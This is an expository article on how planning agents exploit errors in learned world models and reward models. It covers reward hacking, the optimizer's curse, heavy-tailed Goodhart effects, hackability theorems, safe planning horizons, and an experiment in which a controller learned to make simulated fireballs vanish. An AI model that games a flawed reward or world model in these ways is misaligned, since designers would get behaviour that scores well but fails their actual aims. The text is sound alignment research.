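# How planning agents exploit errors in their world models and in their objectives

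## What a planning agent is made of, and the two places it can be wrong

A planning agent is a computer system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions, scores those consequences, and acts on the plan with the best score. Chess programs and the controllers that heat and cool office buildings are examples. The rules of chess provide exact predictions and an exact measure of success, but most other settings provide neither, so engineers let the system learn both from data. A learned *world model* (or *dynamics model*) predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A learned *reward model* scores states, actions or outputs as a substitute for the judgement of the people the system should serve.

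Both models contain errors, so the *planner*, which searches for the plan with the highest predicted score, can settle on a plan that looks good only because one of the models is wrong. Researchers call this *model exploitation* when the error is in the world model and *reward hacking* when it is in the reward. *Reward-model overoptimization* means continuing to optimize a learned reward after the intended outcome has begun to get worse.

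The degree of similarity between these failures matters to a dispute in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. One side argues that reality corrects a system's mistaken predictions but nothing comparable corrects a mistaken objective, and that capabilities will therefore carry over to new situations more reliably than good aims will. To judge that argument, we need to know fairly exactly where each kind of error occurs inside an agent.

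### The value of a policy

The standard mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act to collect reward. Its basic object is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s (a robot's position, say), a set of actions a, a transition model T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in every state.

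Rewards that arrive later count for less. The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ sets the present value of future rewards (Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead the agent takes into account, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

The value of a policy, J(π), is the return it can expect on average. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper that treats the two failures side by side, uses a form of J that separates them neatly. For each state and action, take the number of times the policy can expect to perform that action in that state, and weight a visit at time t by γᵗ. Call these discounted visit counts F_T^π. Then

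J(π) = ⟨R, F_T^π⟩

where the angle brackets mean: multiply the reward of every state-action pair by its visit count, and add everything up. The visit counts record what happens. The reward function records what it is worth.

An agent with learned parts has only estimates, T̂ and R̂, of the real transitions T and the intended objective R. It ranks policies by their *predicted return* ⟨R̂, F_T̂^π⟩, which can differ from their *true return* ⟨R, F_T^π⟩ because of two kinds of error. A *belief error* is a difference between the world model's predictions and what happens, and it makes the visit counts wrong. An *objective error* is a difference between what the reward model scores highly and what the designers want, and it makes the weights on those counts wrong.

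The reward and the transition model play only partly symmetrical roles in the formula. J is linear in the reward, so doubling the reward of one state-action pair doubles that pair's contribution and changes nothing else. J is not linear in the transition model, because changing one probability changes where the agent is likely to be at every later step. Rewards can also take any bounded value, whereas transition probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one.

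The same paper gives the two failures matching definitions. Two transition models T and T′, paired with the same reward function, are *exploitable* if some pair of policies π and π′ has J(π) > J(π′) under T and J(π′) > J(π) under T′. Two reward functions, paired with the same transition model, are *hackable* if the same kind of reversal occurs between them. Both definitions require only that such a pair of policies exists. Model exploitation in the ordinary sense also requires a planner that chooses a plan whose predicted return is high because of the belief error.

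### One planning cycle

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent with a learned world model and a learned reward model, and describes its full planning loop. The agent drives a car around a randomly generated track, seen from above. In each round of planning, the controller generates a batch of random action sequences of length H. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead, one step at a time, starting each step from its previous prediction. The reward model scores every imagined step, and the sum of a sequence's scores is its predicted return. The controller chooses the sequence with the highest predicted return, carries out only its first few actions, observes where the car really is, and plans again.

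Control engineers call this scheme model predictive control. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) combined it with two learned models, including a reward model trained on human feedback, and *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used the same combination in three-dimensional environments. Part of the appeal is that training is safer, because the agent can learn about dangerous states from synthetic trajectories without visiting them.

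Purely random proposals waste effort, so many planners refine them. *ADAPT* (2026), a controller for heating and air conditioning, draws 16 candidate action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best-scoring ones, shifts the distribution towards them, and draws again. After several rounds, the search concentrates on the region with the highest predicted score, regardless of why that score is high.

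A plan of H steps also ignores everything after step H. To account for later rewards, *ADAPT* applies a *value function*, a learned prediction of the total future reward from a given state, to the last imagined state. *FlowMPC* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, also scores candidates by adding the predicted rewards up to the horizon to a value estimate for the rewards after it.

Another way to plan is to train a policy inside the world model and then deploy it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *World Models* for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a tiny controller of 1,088 parameters entirely on play simulated by the world model, then transferred it to the actual game. The search ran over policies instead of action sequences, and it finished before the controller was used in the real game. It still maximized predicted return, so the term "planner"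 covers this method too.

### How each part learns

The world model learns from observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize the average of log T̂_θ(s′ | s, a) over the data, so that the observed next states get the highest possible probability. The transitions don't need labels for how good they were. Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 runs of random play for a car-racing task, and their world model for it had no access to reward. Kazantzidis and colleagues also start from recordings without rewards. They want these to include past failures, because a model needs broad coverage of states and actions to predict well.

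The reward model usually learns from comparisons, since people find it easier to choose between two clips of behaviour than to put a number on either. A person watches clips σ⁰ and σ¹ and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the choice to the learned reward:

P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) = exp R̂(σ⁰) / (exp R̂(σ⁰) + exp R̂(σ¹))

Here R̂(σ) is the predicted reward summed over the clip, and the left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers σ⁰. That probability is 50% when the totals are equal, about 73% when σ⁰ leads by one unit, and about 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts R̂ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether a behaviour is good in any absolute sense.

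Kazantzidis and colleagues also ask why a clip lost, and the reason can change the label. In one setting they suggest, the winner gets a label of 1 if the other clip lost because it was unsafe, and 0.75 if it lost for an ordinary reason, such as slower driving. Training on a label of 0.75 alone moves the two clips' totals towards a gap of about 1.1, whereas training on a label of 1 keeps widening the gap without limit. The reason given therefore affects how strongly the planner will later avoid the losing clip's behaviour.

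The value function learns from later rewards. Sutton (1988) introduced temporal-difference learning, which trains on the difference between successive predictions. In the usual modern form, an agent that moves from s to s′ and receives reward r shifts its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), so it doesn't need to be given the correct value of s. In an agent with a reward model, however, r is the output of R̂, so the value function learns to predict whatever R̂ will output.

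### How far "beliefs" and "values" fit these parts

"Beliefs" is a good label for an agent's world model, better than "values" is for its reward model, because the world model predicts the next state and that prediction can be checked against the state that follows. In many designs, the world model is also separate from the objective. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) points out that a planner can keep one model of the dynamics and optimize for different reward functions without adapting that model.

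Despite its name, the value function belongs with the agent's beliefs, because it predicts how much reward the agent will collect. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls. If a value function predicts a total reward of 0.9 and the agent collects 0.2, the prediction was poor as measured by the agent's own reward, and the value function provides no separate standard. It can still inherit errors from both the world model and the objective. A value function trained on imagined runs picks up the world model's mistakes, and if it is trained on the outputs of a faulty reward model, it may predict the wrong quantity very accurately.

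The reward model R̂ is both the designers' belief about people and the planner's objective. It predicts which of two clips a person will choose, and the designers can test it on comparisons that they kept out of training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that some theorists likewise treat a reward function as an observation of the designer's intent that may be imperfect. But the planner picks the plan that R̂ scores highest without treating R̂ as an estimate of anything else, so any error in R̂ becomes part of its objective. A designer could build a planner that accounts for uncertainty about the reward, but the basic loop described above does not.

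Actual systems don't always keep the world model and the reward separate, either. In Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game, the reward was the number of time steps survived, and the world model predicted when the player would die, so a wrong prediction about death was also a wrong prediction about reward. Kazantzidis and colleagues had people compare clips generated by the world model, so its errors can enter the reward model's data.

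Human preference labels can train the world model instead of the objective. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces R̂(σ) with the log-probability that the world model assigns to the clip. Annotators must then be asked which clip is more physically realistic. If they are asked which clip shows the task done better, they may favour one in which the agent passes through a wall, because the agent arrives sooner.

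The words "beliefs" and "values" are usable with some care, but the mathematics supports a narrower distinction, between errors in the predicted visit counts and errors in the rewards that weight them.

### The wall and the picture

The following invented example compares the two errors. The distances in its first half come from an illustration in *RENEW*. A robot has to reach a goal, and the shortest real route takes 7 steps. The step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the trial ends with the first reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no discount on the first step, the real route has a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

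In case A, the reward model is correct and the world model has one error, a 3-step route to the goal that runs through a solid wall. The route's predicted return is 0.9², or 0.81, but its true return is 0 because the wall stops the robot.

In case B the world model is correct and the fault is in the reward model, which also gives a reward of 1 for arriving at a painted picture of the goal, 3 steps away. Perhaps every clip that people compared during training showed the real goal, so the data contained nothing to distinguish the goal from a picture of it. The predicted return is again 0.81. The true return is again 0, although the robot would arrive where the world model predicts.

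| | Case A: the wall | Case B: the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty part | World model | Reward model |
| Predicted return of the 3-step plan | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Predicted return of the 7-step plan | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| True return of the 3-step plan | 0 | 0 |
| True return of the 7-step plan | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In both cases the planner compares 0.81 with 0.53 and picks the 3-step plan, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison which part is at fault. Each case also meets its formal definition, because the learned models and the true ones rank the two plans in opposite orders.

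A value function does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the planner looks only 5 steps ahead. The real route then collects no reward within the horizon, so the value function has to estimate the reward beyond it. A correct forecast of 0.9 from the fifth step, discounted by 0.9⁵, brings the route's total back to 0.53, but the 3-step plan still scores higher.

The example is simpler than any trained system. Each model has exactly one error, and the plans that exploit the two errors score equally. Real models are wrong by varying amounts in many places, and the planner may find some of these errors far more easily than others. The equal scores also don't reflect what happens after the choice, when the robot in case A hits something its world model did not predict and the robot in case B gets what both of its models predicted. How strongly does the search for a high score favor plans that exploit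 each kind of error? And once the robot has acted, what corrects its mistake about the wall or its mistake about the picture?

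## How choosing the best-looking plan favours errors of both kinds

A planner that compares many plans tends to pick one that its models overrate, even when their estimates for each plan are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and ranks them by those estimates. A planning agent similarly ranks plans by their predicted returns, but it usually compares many more options.

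### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the planner compares n plans. Plan i has a true return vᵢ and a predicted return vᵢ + eᵢ. The error eᵢ averages zero, so the prediction for any one plan is unbiased. Let b be the plan with the highest true return, and let c be the plan the planner chooses, which has the highest predicted return. Then, on average,

predicted return of c ≥ predicted return of b = true return of b ≥ true return of c

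The first step holds because the planner preferred c to b, the second because the prediction for a fixed plan is unbiased, and the third because no plan is truly better than b. So the chosen plan's predicted return is too high on average, unless the errors never change which plan is chosen. This bias comes entirely from choosing among the plans, since each plan's prediction is unbiased on its own.

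The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the plans are equally good. The errors alone then decide the winner, and the overestimate is simply the largest of the n errors. Take two plans with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The larger of the two errors equals

(e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference e₁ − e₂ has standard deviation √2, so its absolute size averages 2/√π, or 1.13, and half of that is 0.56. For n plans the average is the integral of n·x·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ over all x, where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Numerical integration gives these values:

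| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, n. It slightly less than doubles when n goes from a hundred to a million, and it never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The heating controller *ADAPT*, which starts each search with 16 candidates, would overestimate the highest-scoring candidate in its first batch by about 1.8 standard deviations if the candidates were equally good and their errors independent.

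Real differences in value between the plans weaken the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction replaced the figures for three alternatives with unequal true values, because the original simulation contained an error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. An analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so a fairly reliable choice can still come with an inflated estimate.

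Errors that all the plans share also don't affect the choice. Suppose the errors of any two plans have correlation ρ. Each error is then √ρ times a shared draw plus √(1−ρ) times a draw of its own, and only the second part affects how the plans rank. The average overestimate is therefore multiplied by √(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.75 it halves, to 1.25 for 100 plans. Plans scored by a single world model often pass through the same states and share the errors made there, so the table probably overstates the effect for a batch of similar plans.

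### One score, two errors

The error in a predicted return has a part from the world model and a part from the reward model. With R̂ and T̂ for the learned reward and transitions, as before, the difference between predicted and true return is

⟨R̂, F_T̂^π⟩ − ⟨R, F_T^π⟩ = ⟨R, F_T̂^π − F_T^π⟩ + ⟨R̂ − R, F_T̂^π⟩

The first term on the right is the belief part, which is what the wrong visit counts contribute when the intended objective scores them. The second is the objective part, which is what the wrong rewards contribute along the predicted path. The equation is exact, but the split involves a convention. When both models are wrong about the same plan, part of the damage comes from the two errors together, and one could equally well assign that part to beliefs by scoring the reward error along the real path.

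Now suppose that the two parts are independent across plans and normal, with standard deviations σ_B for beliefs and σ_O for the objective. The total error has variance σ_B² + σ_O². Among all plans whose total error happens to equal e, the belief part averages

e × σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_O²)

and the objective part makes up the rest. With equal true returns, the planner's choice depends on the totals alone, so the same average holds for the plan it chooses. The chosen plan's error therefore divides between the two sources in proportion to their variances.

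Suppose σ_B = 2, σ_O = 1 and there are 100 equally good plans. The total error has standard deviation √5, or about 2.24, so the chosen plan's return is overestimated by 2.24 × 2.51, or about 5.6. About 4.5 of that comes from errors in beliefs and 1.1 from errors in the objective, a ratio of four to one. Swapping the two standard deviations swaps these shares. With a million plans, both parts nearly double and the ratio stays the same. An error of a given size affects which plan is chosen in the same way whichever model produced it, but the noisier model contributes more of the overestimate because its errors tend to be larger.

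If an agent's world model improves while its reward model stays the same, reward errors can add more to the overestimate than before. Suppose σ_B falls from 2 to 0.5. The total overestimate drops from 5.6 to 2.8, but the part due to reward errors doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 and now makes up four fifths of the total. This happens because large belief errors had mostly determined which plan the agent chose, and once they shrink, reward errors have more influence on the choice.

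In the calculation so far, all the plans were equally good, so the search could bring no benefit. If the true returns also vary, with standard deviation 2, and σ_B is again 2, the winner of 100 plans scores about 7.5 above the average plan. By the same rule, this lead consists of 3.3 of true return, 3.3 of belief error and 0.8 of objective error. The planner has found a much better plan than a random pick, but the plan's estimated lead over the average is more than twice its true lead. An agent that knew the three variances could discount its estimates to allow for this, but the variances are hard to learn.

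Engineers who examine a finished policy can also have trouble telling the two kinds of error apart. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring rules reward the wrong behaviour and cases where the agent finds a glitch in its training environment. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the rewards and the environment's constraints together define the task. If an agent is trained in a simulator, a glitch that doesn't exist in the real world counts as a belief error. The distinction still matters for repairs, because engineers need to change the reward in the first case and fix the simulator in the second.

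### Errors with heavy tails

The division by variance depends on the normal distribution, which almost never produces extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when extreme values are more likely. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive number t. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed draws is very large, it is usually because one draw was enormous, whereas with normal draws both are usually somewhat large.

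Kwa and colleagues consider a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and select only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold. If the true value has no upper limit and the error's tail is thin enough (a normal tail qualifies), the average true value of the selected outcomes grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, this average eventually falls back to that of outcomes picked at random, because the search is then selecting only for error.

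An invented example shows how this changes the shares of error that come from beliefs and from the objective. The belief error is still normal with standard deviation 2, but the objective error is 0 for nearly every plan and 100 for one plan in 10,000, which again gives it a standard deviation of about 1. (This is not strictly a heavy tail, since it stops at 100, but it behaves like one over the range that matters.) With 100 equally good plans, there is a 1% chance that at least one is overrated, and the objective error of the chosen plan averages 1.0, close to the 1.1 in the normal case. With 10,000 plans, the chance is 63% and the average is 63, compared with 1.7 for normal errors with the same variances. A reward model can therefore look like the smaller source of error in a modest search and become almost the only source in a large one.

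Developers who train language models against a learned reward usually try to limit the damage by penalizing *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this does not protect against a heavy tail. They take the outcomes that score above a very high value t and raise their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. As t grows, this adds at least c to the average score in the limit. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t, and with a heavy tail this goes to zero as t grows. The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the original, apart from very rare outputs with extremely high scores, and does no more good.

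Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way. In two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, they found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the ones they found were too rare under the starting policy, and their scores too low, to support the construction. They did not search the whole space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

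Even when errors have a light tail, selecting for higher scores can stop improving the true value if the error depends on that value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The score is unbiased at every true value, and the errors are normal wherever they occur. But an extremely high score is far more likely to come from an outcome of moderate value with a large error than from an excellent outcome with none. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outcomes approaches 1, the top of the range in which errors occur, instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the outcomes with errors, a very high threshold mostly selects those with true values close to 1. Learned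 models are often least accurate where they have little data. If the plans in those regions are also of moderate value, selecting for higher predicted scores will eventually stop improving a planner's results in the same way.

The two kinds of error differ in how large they can get. If the intended reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, neither a plan's true return nor the belief part of the error can exceed the effective horizon, however wrong the visit counts are. The objective part has no limit unless the designers bound the reward model's output.

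### When the models rank policies in the wrong order

The optimizer's curse concerns averages over random errors. Another question is whether, for one particular pair of models, some improvement on paper makes things worse in reality.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question for rewards. It is the source of the definition given earlier, under which a reward function is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. Its example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is not hackable, because it never ranks two combinations in the opposite order from the owner, although it sometimes scores them equally when the owner prefers one. A reward of 1 for the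 attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

A reward that leaves out fine detail also may or may not be hackable. If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen even though they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

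The robot has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that the safe cases disappear in larger policy sets that contain an *open subset*, which means, roughly, some policy together with all the policies one gets by changing its action probabilities slightly. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that J is linear in the visit counts, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which its value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other.

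*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses the same question for transition models. The proof for rewards does not apply to them, because J is not linear in the transition probabilities and each transition model produces its own visit counts.

The paper gets round this by treating J as a function of the policy's action probabilities. For a finite set of states and actions, the value of a policy is the solution of a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities. J is therefore smooth, and its values on a small region determine its values everywhere else. At any policy, let ∇J₁ and ∇J₂ be the directions of steepest improvement under the two models. If they point in different directions, some small step improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, and the policies before and after that step form an exploiting pair. If they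 point in the same direction throughout an open region, the agreement extends to all policies, and the two models rank them identically. Theorem 1 therefore states that, on a policy set with an open subset, any two value functions that are neither constant nor identical in their rankings must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem applies to errors in either the transition model or the reward, and it yields the earlier theorem on hacking as a special case.

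The reversals also occur among policies that a sensible planner would consider. Theorem 1 applies to the policies within any fixed positive margin of the best one, and to those that choose one action with, say, 99% probability or more in every state, because both sets contain an open subset.

The theorem establishes that reversals exist but not how large they are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives some examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10, comparing policies that choose a given action with the same probability in every state. In the first, a transition model that put up to 81% of its probability on the wrong next states reversed some rankings, but by no more than 0.66 in return. Another, with up to 64% misplaced, reversed rankings by as much as 4.35. A third, made by blurring the true transitions towards a uniform distribution, misplaced up to 14% and reversed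 nothing. The direction of an error can matter more than its size. A reversal also doesn't have to cause harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that their own definition also counts policies that score badly but would in fact be excellent, and that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find one that solves climate change.

#### From exploitation to hacking, but not back

The 2026 paper also proves that every instance of exploitation has a counterpart in hacking. Suppose π is better than π′ in reality and the world model has them the other way round. Keep the real transitions and define a new reward

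R′ = F_T^π′ − F_T^π

The reward R′ is positive for each state and action that π′ visits more often than π, and negative for each one that π′ visits less often. Under R′, policy π′ scores higher than π by the squared length of the difference between their visit counts, which is positive. Policy π scores higher under the true reward R, so R and R′ are hackable.

The construction uses the faulty world model only to identify the two policies whose ranking it reverses. R′ need not agree with the world model about any other policy or resemble a reward that anyone would train. The result shows that a reward error can reproduce any single reversal a belief error causes, but not that the two errors are equally large, likely or easy for a planner to find.

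The reverse construction fails. Suppose one reward gives 1 whenever the agent takes action a₁, and a second gives 1 whenever it takes a₂. One policy always takes a₁ and the other always takes a₂. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no transition model can reverse the ranking under either reward, because neither reward depends on the state. So, at least in the theory, some errors in the objective cannot be reproduced by errors in the world model.

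#### Finite sets of policies

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps with errors in the reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite list, there is a different, non-constant reward that never reverses its rankings. Their proof gradually rotates the reward function and stops when it rates two policies equal, just before it would reverse their order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that is not indifferent between all the policies ranks them in one order or its exact reverse, so the rotation has no intermediate ranking to stop at.

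No such guarantee holds for transition models. The paper presents this as an unfortunate contrast, but exploitation is impossible in its counterexample. The example has two states and a correct action in each, which earns a reward of 1. The list contains a policy that always takes the correct action, one that never does, and one that takes the same action everywhere and is therefore correct in only one state. The first earns the maximum under every transition model, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between, so every model ranks the policies the same way. The guarantee fails because it requires two models whose rankings differ without reversing any pair of policies. The paper leaves open which finite lists do admit two such models, and considers a simple answer unlikely.

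### How the planning horizon magnifies each error

A reversal in how two models rank policies may not matter if the returns differ by only 0.001, so the paper introduces a tolerance ε. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ such that the return of π is more than ε higher than that of π′ under one model and more than ε lower under the other. The tolerance makes it possible to determine how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

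The calculation starts from the *simulation lemma*, a result that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It limits how much the value of one policy can differ between two models. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, write h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), let η be the largest error in the reward for any state and action, and let δ be the largest fraction of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states, again over every state and action. In its original form, the lemma limits the difference to

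ηh + γδh²

The contribution of reward error grows in proportion to the horizon, and that of transition error in proportion to the horizon squared. A wrong reward contributes at most η per step, over effectively h steps. A wrong transition can leave the agent in the wrong place for the rest of the run, which can affect all the later rewards, and this can happen at any of the h steps.

The original form becomes useless at long horizons. With δ = 0.01 and h = 1,000 it allows a difference of 9,990, although no return can exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to an assumption in the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh δ of its probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track the overlap between the two predicted distributions instead. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives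 each step, so after t steps at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains. With δ = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 steps. When the rewards are exactly right, the largest possible difference is then

G = h − h / (1 + (h−1)δ)

At h = 1,000 this gives 909, and Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound exactly.

The step from G to a safe horizon is short. Suppose that π beats π′ by more than ε in reality and loses to it by more than ε in the world model. Add the two margins and regroup them by policy. The world model's error about π plus its error about π′ must exceed 2ε. Neither error can be larger than G, so G must exceed ε. Whenever G is at most ε, therefore, no such pair exists. Setting G equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*:

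H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

At any effective horizon up to H, the two models cannot rank two plans in opposite orders with a gap of more than ε in each model. A quick estimate of H is √(ε/δ), which never exceeds H.

When the tolerance is 1, the largest reward a single step can give, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. If the world model misplaces at most 1% of its probability, δ is 0.01 and the safe horizon is 1 + 1/0.1, or 11.

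The paper's worst case shows where the 11 comes from. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a good state and 0 in a bad state, which it can never leave. In reality, action 0 keeps the agent in the good state, and action 1 has a 1% chance of moving it to the bad one. The world model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always staying in the good state is worth 11, and taking the 1% risk at every step is worth 10. The world model therefore ranks the worse action higher, and an agent that plans with it loses exactly 1 in return. At a horizon of 100, the two returns are 100 and about 50, so the same 1% error loses the agent nearly half of the maximum return.

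The paper contains no matching calculation for rewards. The following one is this text's own and needs only elementary steps. Let the world model be exact and let the learned reward be wrong by at most η for every state and action. The value of any policy is then wrong by at most ηh, because the discounted visit counts add up to h. By the same regrouping as before, a reversal of more than ε on both sides requires ηh to exceed ε. So no such reversal exists as long as

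h ≤ ε/η

With a tolerance of 1 and a reward error of 1% of the range, the safe horizon is 100. In general, no longer horizon can be guaranteed safe. If the true reward is 0.01 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and the learned reward swaps these values, the reversal is exactly 1 at a horizon of 100.

| Largest error for any state and action | Safe horizon, transition error only | Safe horizon, reward error only |
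|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 10 |
| 1% | 11 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 10,000 |

To plan safely over about 100 steps, the agent needs a world model with a hundredth of the error that it can tolerate in its reward model. The contrast grows if the tolerance is a share of the maximum return instead of a fixed amount. If the designers accept reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum, a 1% reward error is safe at every horizon because it never causes a loss of more than 1% of the maximum, whereas a 1% transition error stops being safe at a horizon of about 12 steps.

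These figures concern the order of two policies. Lobel and Parr show that when an agent plans in the wrong model, the policy that looks best there falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the largest difference in value. With exact rewards, a 1% transition error and a horizon of 11, the shortfall is at most 2 out of 11.

### What the percentages leave out

By this calculation, false beliefs harm long-range plans much more than false values do, contrary to the intuition that objectives are more fragile. But the calculation compares worst cases under conditions that learned models may never meet.

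Both bounds depend on the single worst state and action, even if the agent never encounters them. In the earlier example of the robot and the wall, the world model was completely wrong about one step, so δ was 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the general bound allows a reversal of up to 9. The actual reversal was 0.28, the margin by which the route through the wall scored higher in the world model. The reversal was also 0.28 in the example of the painted picture of the goal, where the reward error was 1 and the general bound was 10. The worst case for transition errors also requires a bad state that the agent cannot leave. If the effects of a mistake last only a few steps, a wrong transition loses the agent only a few steps' reward, and the quadratic growth disappears.

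A 1% error is also not necessarily equally hard to achieve in the two models. The measure δ ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the right one. If a world model predicts with certainty that a robot will stop one millimetre from where it actually stops, the predicted and actual distributions do not overlap, and δ is 1. The formula then gives a safe horizon of 2 steps at a tolerance of 1, even if the model is excellent for every practical purpose. The theory does not establish whether a reward model that is off by 1% of the reward range everywhere is easier to build than a world model with a δ of 1%.

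The more serious limit concerns rewards. A bound of η has to hold for every state and action, but people's comparisons only constrain the learned reward on the kind of behaviour they have seen. Elsewhere it can take any value the network outputs. The world model's error δ cannot exceed 1, because probabilities must add up to one, but η has no such limit. If a reward model is accurate to 0.01 on familiar states and overrates one unfamiliar state by 50, then η is 50, and at a tolerance of 1 there is no safe horizon. A faulty world model makes this worse, since it can predict that the agent will reach states that do not exist, which nobody could have included in the reward model's data.

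Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward model's output prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but that the cap may introduce another error into the objective. Profits from trading have heavy tails, for example, so an agent that trades shares under a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

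## What experiments have measured for learned dynamics and learned rewards

Theory can bound how badly a faulty model could mislead a planner, but only experiments can show how badly learned models actually do. An experiment has to compare a behaviour's predicted return with its true return. For a world model, the true return is fairly easy to measure, because the experimenter can run the policy in the real environment. For a reward model, someone has to judge whether the behaviour is what people want, and collecting thousands of human judgements is expensive. Researchers therefore often use a second, larger reward model in place of human judges.

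### Fireballs that never form

Ha and Schmidhuber made an early measurement in 2018 with their fireball game, which runs on VizDoom, a research version of the video game *Doom*. In their world model, one network compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and another predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player will die. The prediction is a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, so it can represent separate possibilities, such as a monster shooting or not shooting. A run lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and a player solves the game by surviving for more than 750 steps on average.

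In the first trials, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish, which no movement can do in the actual game. The controller also received the world model's hidden state, the network's internal memory of the run so far. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player read the game engine's memory, and they think this access helped the controller find ways to manipulate the simulation.

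They then varied the *temperature* τ, which controls how randomly the simulation samples each next frame from the predicted distribution. At a low temperature, it nearly always produces the most likely frame. They trained one controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 runs of the actual game.

| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the actual game | Overestimate |
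|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

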